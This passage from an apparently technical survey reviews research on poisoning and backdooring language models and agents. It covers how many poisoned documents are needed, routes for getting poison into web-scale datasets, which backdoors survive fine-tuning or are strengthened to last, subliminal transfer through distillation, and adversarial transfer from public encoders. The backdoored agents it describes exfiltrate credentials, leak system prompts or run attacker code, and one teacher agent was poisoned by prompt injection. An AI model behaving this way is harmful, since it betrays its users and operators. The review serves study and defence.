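An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything is in a different position, because every clean example works against them. That was the case with the drifting sensor detector, where the limit depended on the attacker's share $p$. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the same question for language models. They trained models with a share $\epsilon$ of corrupted text and measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text, compared with a matching clean model. The results roughly fitted a power law:

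$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with $\epsilon$, and the clean model sits at a well-defined optimum, then $a$ should generally be 2. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. In their language models, the exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain this using data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, though they present the explanation as a hypothesis for real language models. Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents should do less general harm as the training set grows, at least for a given model.

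### Harder behaviour and complete training

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor behaviour because it is easy to teach and measure. They say they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. When they kept training the Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Their largest model was also small compared with commercial systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model.

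A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour through the whole training process. Whenever an AI agent that operates a computer by typing commands met the trigger, it was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's address. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned web text. Each model then had three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on example tasks, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a computer can mark.

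One study compared a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, with a trigger that occurs in ordinary user requests, a company's name inside a file path. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

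So pretraining poison can produce a harmful action in a finished agent. The amount it took was far above 250 documents, though.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | either | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | either | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | ordinary | 100 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
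| 4 billion | rare | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | rare | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | rare | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | rare | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | rare | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 10.5% |
| 4 billion | ordinary | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 92.7% |

The documents in Hu and colleagues' study are shorter. They work out at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the gibberish attack used, and the final success rate in runs with that many documents never exceeded 1.4%.

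We can't tell from these figures whether the harder attack also depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The same 50,000 documents worked on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the larger model, which was trained on more clean text. The extra clean text seems to have diluted the poison. But each result comes from a single run, and in three runs of one setup, with the rare trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 0.1% poisoning, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

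At a fixed 0.1%, larger models were more vulnerable to this attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite after clean fine-tuning, for poison that used no trigger and was meant to make models prefer one company to a competitor, such as Boeing to Airbus. At 0.1% poison, the smallest base model (65 million parameters) favoured the attacker's choice 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest (1.3 billion) 19 points more often. Clean fine-tuning reduced the gap to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The two results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers everyday questions but rarely changes what it does when a trigger appears.

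The 250-document finding therefore holds for simple backdoors in base models of up to 13 billion parameters. It shows that an attacker doesn't always need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, but it doesn't establish a number that applies to every model and attack. The evidence for harmful actions that survive complete training comes from smaller models with much larger amounts of poisoned data. The next section covers whether such backdoors survive further adaptation by a customer.

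### Does more clean data make a model safe?

The gibberish experiments showed that extra clean data may fail to weaken a backdoor. In the German-answering experiment described earlier, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even make the backdoor work. They also varied the share of poisoned examples in a training set of 30,000. With no poison, the model never answered in German. With 30% poison, it answered the user called Michael in German 58.7% of the time, but with 100% poison, the rate was zero again. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict how well the backdoor works, because the result also depends on what the clean examples contain.

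In a second experiment, the poison was 600 requests from Michael for a bird species, each answered with a name from Audubon's 1838 *Birds of America* that is no longer in use. A model fine-tuned on these alone wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of its replies to Michael on other subjects. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the rate rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another. Replies to other users stayed mostly modern.

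The effect has conditions:

- The poison needs a trigger that the clean data lacks. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.
- The clean data has to resemble the poison. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to zero. When they replaced only half, it fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the new answers came from.
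- There has to be enough poison. With 100,000 clean lists, one model needed about 500 poisoned examples. A second model, with a smaller training set, needed a few thousand.
- Extreme dilution does eventually help. Once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data lowered the success rate again.

Clean data did help in one of the earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review. Attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the data on which answers people prefer failed to create a backdoor that worked on all requests. Training on clean data after the poisoning, as in the Pythia runs, can also weaken a backdoor.

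Whether more clean data offers protection therefore depends on the kind of data. The utility's own alarms are the kind that strengthened the effect, since they share a task and a format with the contractor's records. Any feature found only in the contractor's records, such as a site code or a turn of phrase, could then serve as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but have not tested this.

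### Changing a dataset after its publication

The researchers in these experiments controlled the training data, so they didn't have to break into anything. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could poison a dataset that other people compile. They found two weaknesses, both caused by a gap between when somebody checks the content and when somebody else collects it.

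The first is the expired-domain problem that the NIST survey mentions, which affects datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. The image datasets from LAION, a German non-profit, work this way. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that they pair the addresses of images with the text found beside them, and that users must download the images themselves.

Carlini and colleagues measured how vulnerable ten such datasets were. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain several hundred million images, for $60. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its publishers spent compiling it. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning error messages instead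 of images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made an image-recognition model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials, even though the attacker could not alter the captions. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

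The second weakness affects websites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. If a malicious edit is in place when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed the edit. Souly and colleagues report an estimate that an attacker might have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open dataset for language models.

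These costs and percentages describe the datasets of 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers of all ten, and six adopted the hash checks described earlier. They also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. They told Wikipedia about the timing problem and proposed saving articles in random order for each snapshot, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert bad ones.

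The repair was incomplete. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Two older datasets had them, but nearly all the download tools ignored them. LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion images, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which don't reveal whether an image has changed. LAION (2024) reissued that dataset in August 2024 to remove links to suspected child abuse material, and the new version is still a set of links paired with text. heise online's news report *RE-LAION-5B* says the database holds a hash of each image file as well as its address. Those hashes would reveal changed images if the downloader checked them.

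### Getting past crawlers and filters

Most text for language models reaches developers through public web archives such as Common Crawl, which collects roughly 2 billion pages a month. Common Crawl stores the content of each page, so an attacker who buys a lapsed domain can't change what it has already saved. The attacker has to get text onto a page before the crawler visits, and that text then has to pass the developers' filters.

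Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and inserted poison into saved copies, so nothing went onto a live site. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for length, language and quality that the developers of Dolma 3 use. Together:

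$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that feasible with automated posting. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments, if the pages were ones that the crawler went on to visit.

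This is an estimate of access and cannot be combined directly with the 250-document result. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much poison. The estimate also leaves out websites' defences against automated posting. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the gibberish poison, the kind for which 250 documents are known to be enough, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived. Online advertisements, another way to put text on somebody else's page, failed because the text saved by the crawler did not include them.

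Propaganda campaigns provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched the Common Crawl web archive for material from several campaigns. The archive held 37 English-language articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Some state-media text has also reached a finished model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open base model, continued a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word when the researchers gave it the opening.

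Other campaigns had less success. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but Llama produced none of the site's text in the same test. Common Crawl had also archived many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, without their articles, because the sites load articles with a script that the crawler does not run.

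DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the 250-document result as a threat to "very large" models of 13 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about thirty times that size. A model that can recite a propaganda article has memorised it, but this does not mean that it has a backdoor or will repeat the article's claims when asked a question. The audit shows that a persistent publisher can get tens of thousands of pages into the main public source of training text. It could not show how the Pravda pages affect a model, because most of them appeared after Llama's training data ends in December 2023.

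## Does a backdoor in a base model survive fine-tuning?

A utility that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean records may not remove a backdoor that an attacker hid in the weights. In tests published since late 2025, some backdoors survived clean fine-tuning almost unchanged, while others nearly disappeared. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) cites several studies of clean fine-tuning as a remedy that needs few resources, including *Fine-tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha et al., 2022).

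### What fine-tuning pushes against

Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger, so any change to the backdoor is a side effect of weight updates made for other reasons. If the utility's own alarms did contain the trigger, with correct labels, fine-tuning would push the weights away from the backdoor.

That side effect can go either way. Zhan and colleagues work it out for a single training step. Let $B$ be the model's loss on the attacker's chosen behaviour, which is low when the model readily does what the attacker wants at the trigger. Let $b_i$ be the rate at which $B$ rises as weight number $i$ increases, and let $c_i$ be the same rate for the loss on clean data. A clean training step of size $\eta$ changes weight $i$ by $-\eta\, c_i$, so the change in $B$ is roughly

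$$\Delta B \approx -\eta \sum_i b_i\, c_i$$

The sum covers every weight in the model. If it is positive, $B$ falls, so the clean data reinforces the backdoor. If it is negative, the clean data weakens the backdoor. If the two tasks depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and the backdoor stays about the same. Survival should therefore depend on the backdoor's initial strength and on what Zhan and colleagues call its compatibility with the clean training. The formula is reliable only for one small step, and the rates change over the thousands of steps in a real training run.

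Fine-tuning is most likely to remove a backdoor when the clean data contains something like the trigger, or when training is long enough to overwrite the weights the backdoor depends on. There is little reason to think a short run that barely changes the weights will remove it.

### Early attacks

Some early attacks relied on the customer leaving certain weights unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, the latent backdoor, which sits in layers of an image model that the attacker expects the customer to keep frozen. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the customer trained every layer. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) described how to poison the weights of pre-trained language models, using rare words as triggers.

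Other backdoors stay dormant in the published model and become active only after a customer fine-tunes it on clean data. Jin and colleagues reported success rates of up to 97% for one such backdoor in image models, though the attacker had to anticipate the kind of task the customer would train for.

### Backdoors that survived

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents with a backdoor that sent a user's private details to the attacker's server. For a customer-service agent, they trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on retail tasks at a poisoning rate of 50%. To simulate an unsuspecting developer, they then fine-tuned the compromised models on clean sets of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples. In each set, 70 examples were airline tasks and the rest were general examples of tool use. When the trigger appeared in new airline tasks, the attack succeeded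 more than 90% of the time, even after training on the largest set.

For an agent that navigates websites, the researchers used a poisoning rate of 25%. They then fine-tuned the compromised model on the dataset they had poisoned, with every poisoned example removed, which seemed the clean training most likely to remove the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. Ordinary task performance improved at first in these tests, so a developer who tracked only that would have seen nothing wrong.

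They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Starting from a customer-service model with 5% poisoning, they trained on 200 clean tasks and rewarded only task completion. Over three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. Training did not penalize the backdoor, because none of the tasks contained the trigger and an agent can leak data while still completing its task.

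*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a word. Once the input passes a set length, the model reveals its system prompt, the operator's confidential instructions. The researchers planted the backdoor using a dataset of coding questions, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. This reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so testing accuracy would not have shown which model had the backdoor.

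Unlike a rare word, a length trigger can easily turn up in clean data. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues mixed 100 correctly labelled examples of the triggering length into the poisoned data. The attack then succeeded 94.9% of the time with a backdoor triggered by any length above a threshold, and 78.1% of the time with one that needs an exact length. Long news articles might have weakened the system-prompt backdoor in a similar way, but the researchers didn't test this, and they tried only this one pair of tasks.

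### Backdoors that mostly disappeared

Developers of coding agents often start from somebody else's model. The company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Zhan and colleagues backdoored three open coding models so that a certain comment in a program's source code made the agent upload a file of credentials. They then trained each model as a developer would, first with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of successful work and then with reinforcement learning on 1,600 software tasks.

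Before this training, the attack worked on all 100 test inputs. After the supervised stage, it worked on 8% of them in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning left those rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues say they can't yet explain such increases or tell whether they would recur. They also cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which backdoors that insert vulnerable code survived reinforcement learning meant to make a model safer.

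Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records lowered it to 2%. The novelty of those records may not explain the whole drop, because they also came from failed attempts at tasks instead of successful ones.

These percentages depend on how the data is divided. Zhan and colleagues had earlier divided it so that some tasks could appear in both the attacker's share and the developer's. With that division, supervised fine-tuning left attack success at 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one. The backdoor also damaged the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the two versions would have had good reason to reject the backdoored one.

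Other studies also found that ordinary backdoors fade. Jin and colleagues note that plain fine-tuning can overwrite them, and Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors weakened slowly as training continued on clean data.

### Backdoors built to last

An attacker who expects the customer to fine-tune the model can prepare for it. To test their explanation that a backdoor's strength and compatibility affect its survival, Zhan and colleagues made many versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed in backdoor strength but had about the same compatibility. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoor kept a 23% success rate and the strongest up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, more compatible backdoors generally survived better. The researchers could hold each factor only roughly constant, so these comparisons support the explanation but don't establish how much each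 factor contributes.

The backdoored models then received extra training before release, meant to raise both strength and compatibility. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%, and the rate was 76% after reinforcement learning. The smallest model's final rate rose from 7% to 22% and the largest model's from 8% to 36%. The finished agents were no worse at ordinary programming tasks than those with the plain backdoor.

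*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another attack designed to survive successive rounds of clean training, first on the backdoor's own task and then on programming and mathematics. Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their coding agents, using the same data split as before. After supervised fine-tuning, the adapted attack still worked 52% of the time, compared with 40% for the plain backdoor and 80% for their own method.

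| Study | Backdoored model | Clean training afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Customer-service agent, 50% poisoning | 1,000 to 5,000 examples, mostly general tool use | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Web agent, 25% poisoning | The original dataset without the poison | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | Model that reveals its system prompt | An unrelated task, sorting news articles | About 40% |
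| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agent (7 billion parameters), plain backdoor | 5,000 records of similar work | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same agent, backdoor strengthened before release | The same 5,000 records | 74% |

It isn't clear why Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors survived fine-tuning so much better than the plain ones in Zhan and colleagues' study. Heavy poisoning doesn't obviously explain the difference, because Zhan and colleagues also planted their backdoor with equal numbers of triggered and clean examples. Unfamiliar clean data doesn't obviously explain it either, because the web agent kept its backdoor after training on the dataset its attackers had started from. Zhan and colleagues' long clean training could be a factor, at 3,000 updates of eight examples each, or almost five passes through the clean records, but so could the studies' different tasks, triggers and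 training settings.

Many of these tests assume an attacker who knows a lot about the customer. In Boisvert and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives information and issues commands. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the type of work and the software that runs the agent, and can practise on records similar to the developer's. Someone who poisons a general-purpose model years before a utility turns it into an alarm sorter would know much less.

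Hu and colleagues did test an attacker who knows nothing about the later training, in the pretraining experiments described in the previous section. Their backdoor barely showed in the base model, which had not yet learned the conversation format the finished agent would use. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor appeared. In the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate over 32 attempts reached 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and the two later training stages barely changed it.

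Those results came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the final figure was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of reply more easily than a learned fact.

### When a low success rate is still dangerous

A success rate of 7% would be poor for an attacker with one chance, but many triggers can be tried repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who placed the trigger in 30 different files would succeed at least once with probability

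$$1 - 0.93^{30} \approx 89\%$$

Repeating the same input helps an attacker less than it would if each attempt were independent. Hu and colleagues' agent with the rare trigger obeyed 1.8% of the time on a single attempt. At that rate, 32 independent attempts would have worked at least once on about 44% of prompts, but the measured figure was 10.5% because the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. An attacker therefore gains more from varying the input than from repeating it.

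Fine-tuning on clean alarms may well reduce a utility's risk from an inherited backdoor, but the utility can't tell by how much, because it can't measure attack success without the trigger. Defences such as *Patronus* (2025) try to identify and mitigate backdoors in pre-trained language models directly, instead of relying on ordinary fine-tuning.

### Inheriting a flaw through another model's output

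A downstream system can also inherit a flaw from a model whose weights it never used. In a practice called distillation, developers often train a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. For instance, a utility with too few records of rare faults might have a large model write thousands of example alarms to train a smaller one, and any flaw in the large model could affect those examples.

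Sometimes the bad behaviour is plainly visible in the output. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool results that a teacher agent read while it collected training examples for a student model. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and its mistakes became training data, so the attacker could poison the student through prompt injection without touching the dataset. After fine-tuning on that data, the student followed the same hidden instructions 100% of the time in the customer-service test, up from 17%, and about 92% of the time in the web test, up from 41%.

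In other cases, a person reading the training data would find nothing to remove. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining answers often came to prefer the same animal.

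The effect can transfer a backdoor. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students from the same base model on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. The teachers did so on 95.5%. Neither the students nor the teachers answered other prompts in French.

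Along with the written numbers, those students received the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next tokens at each position. A company has these probabilities when it distils a model it runs itself. Training on the written numbers alone required 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before dropping to 8.5% by the end.

### Does the student need the same base model?

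Cloud and colleagues found that the preference didn't pass between models with different bases, and offered a mathematical reason. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a training step that imitates any of the teacher's output will, under certain conditions, move the student's weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the teacher's bias shifts its choice of numbers in ways unrelated to meaning, so only a network with nearly the same internal structure can link those shifts back to the bias.

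*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. This raised the counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a student trained on an ordinary model's answers.

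A trait can sometimes pass between models that don't share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats as its favourite in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few per cent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

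In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied one kind of difference between teacher and student models at a time, mostly using models with only 160 million parameters. They found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, but it was usually much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in different orders, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

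The gap narrowed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written numbers. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. Part of the signal was less hidden, because the probabilities covered animal names even where the text contained none. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the calculation in a related experiment, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

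Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9% without any system prompt, not far above the 8.9% before training. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained every weight of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

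Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters in commercial training, where the data is larger and more varied. Ordinary prose may transmit such influence better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which an influence passed between different model families through natural-language text. A utility that buys a distilled alarm sorter would therefore want the sorter's provenance record to name both the base model and the model that wrote the training data.

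## Why can an attack built on a public model work on systems derived from it?

An adversarial example exploits a mistake that normal training left in the base model, whereas the backdoors in the last section had to be planted. Systems derived from that model often make the same mistake.

If the base model is public, an attacker can look for these mistakes in private. They run much the same calculation as in training, but they keep the weights fixed, work out how each number in the input affects the error, and change the input to increase the error. They can then use the altered input in a transfer attack on the derived system.

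Suppose the utility also checks drone photographs of its power lines for cracked insulators, using a public image model that it has trained a little further on its own photographs. An attacker who wanted a crack to go unnoticed couldn't download the utility's model, but they could download the public one and practise the attack on it. Most of the experiments below use images, partly because pixels are easier than words to change slightly.

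### What fine-tuning leaves in place

The crack detector computes $h(g(x))$ for a photograph $x$. The inherited part, $g$, is the feature extractor, also called an encoder or a backbone. It turns the photograph into a representation, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The task-specific part, $h$, turns the representation into an answer.

Let $g_0$ be the public encoder and $g_1$ the utility's fine-tuned version. Suppose fine-tuning moves the representation of any input by at most $\varepsilon$:

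$$\|g_1(x) - g_0(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x$$

The attacker finds a small alteration $\delta$ that shifts the public encoder's representation by a distance $D = \|g_0(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\|$. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives a minimum for the shift in the utility's encoder. Travel from $g_0(x)$ to $g_0(x+\delta)$ by way of the utility's two representations:

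$$D \le \|g_0(x) - g_1(x)\| + \|g_1(x) - g_1(x+\delta)\| + \|g_1(x+\delta) - g_0(x+\delta)\|$$

The first and last steps are each at most $\varepsilon$, so the middle one must cover the rest:

$$\|g_1(x+\delta) - g_1(x)\| \ge D - 2\varepsilon$$

If $D$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the alteration shifts the utility's representation by at least 6. With the same $D$, the bound guarantees nothing if $\varepsilon$ is 5 or more. Swapping the two encoders in the argument gives a maximum shift of $D + 2\varepsilon$, or 14 when $\varepsilon$ is 2. This upper limit helps the defender, because small alterations that barely shift the base encoder's representation can't shift a lightly fine-tuned copy's much either.

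In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$ exactly, because it has to hold for every input, including the attacker's, and the utility can measure it only on the inputs it tries. The bound can also understate the risk. If fine-tuning rotated all the representations in the same way, $\varepsilon$ could be very large, yet every shift would keep its full length.

### Why a large shift may not change the answer

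Shifting a representation doesn't always produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. Suppose the representation has two numbers, and $h$ reports a crack whenever the first is above zero. A photograph of a cracked insulator has the representation $(3, 0)$. If the attacker moves it to $(3, 10)$, $h$ still reports a crack, while a much smaller shift to $(-1, 0)$ makes $h$ miss it.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a related result for any $h$ that computes a weighted sum for each possible answer and picks the highest. The answer $y$ can't change as long as the shift is shorter than

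$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{|f_y - f_j|}{\|w_y - w_j\|}$$

where $f_y$ and $f_j$ are the scores for the current answer and for another answer $j$, and $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the weights behind those scores. In the example this distance is 3. A longer shift may or may not change the answer, depending on its direction.

The direction in which an attack shifts a model's representation of an input can greatly affect the damage it does. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) tested attacks on private systems built on public encoders for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The systems recognised imagined movements, emotions or epileptic seizures. The attacker had the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings of each class, but could not query the private system. An attack that simply shifted the representation lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies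 on each class, by 5.93 percentage points on average across the general-purpose encoders. An attack that used the labelled recordings to estimate where each class lay, and shifted the representation away from the correct class, lowered it by 22.90 points.

An attacker who knows nothing about $h$ can instead make the encoder produce a chosen representation. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) picks one target image and alters other images until the encoder gives them nearly the same representation as the target. Two inputs with identical representations must get identical answers, whatever $h$ is. The feature-collision attack described earlier uses the same idea to poison training data rather than to alter live inputs. Averaged over ten encoders, between 61% and 100% of the altered images got the target's label, depending on which datasets the attacker and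 the victim used. Those encoders were small and pre-trained on tiny images, so the rates may not hold for the large encoders in current use.

### Attacks from one encoder on many systems

The main studies of this kind date from 2024 and early 2025, and the encoders they used are now old. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, started from CLIP, a widely used public model that links images with text. They altered pictures so that CLIP's internal representation of every region changed direction, without changing any pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. They then gave the pictures to more than 20 other models that do four kinds of task:

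- Labelling every region of a picture was the most affected. One model's score for how well its regions matched the true ones fell from 54.07 to 6.13.
- Object detectors kept on average 29% of their normal performance on kinds of object they had trained on, and 14% on new kinds.
- Captions got much worse. One model's score on a standard measure fell from 106.9 to 57.0.
- Models that answer questions about pictures kept 67% of their normal performance. Hu, Gu and colleagues suggest that these models often guess from the wording of the question, so they depend less on the picture.

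The 67% figure is consistent with the earlier point that a damaged representation does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. But it is not very reassuring about the question-answering models, because a system that relies less on the image has other problems.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the more typical case of a public model that a customer fine-tunes. The researchers took image models pre-trained in three different ways, fine-tuned each on ten datasets, and attacked the fine-tuned models with examples made using only the public versions. The average attack success rate was 93.11% when fine-tuning changed all the weights and 95.22% with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the original weights.

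These averages may overstate the attack's effect because Zheng and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success, including any the model would have given without an attack. The success rate also varied widely, from 37.09% to over 99% for one pre-training method. In a separate comparison on four datasets, it was 93.07% for the smallest model and 75.25% for the largest.

The most systematic of these studies is *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (first posted in January 2025), in which Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained 352 models from 21 public backbones on four datasets. They fine-tuned each model in one of four ways, adding either one or three new final layers and training either those layers alone or all the weights. They then compared about 20,000 pairs of models that shared a backbone, with one as the victim and the other as the attacker's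 stand-in, to see which facts about the victim's training helped the attacker most.

For an attacker building a stand-in for the victim's model, the most useful thing to know was whether the victim had trained all the weights or only the final layers. Knowing the victim's dataset was the next most useful, and knowing the number of new layers hardly helped. When the victim had trained only the final layers, attacks built on the stand-in worked almost as well as attacks with full access to the victim's model. They were much less effective when the victim had trained all the weights.

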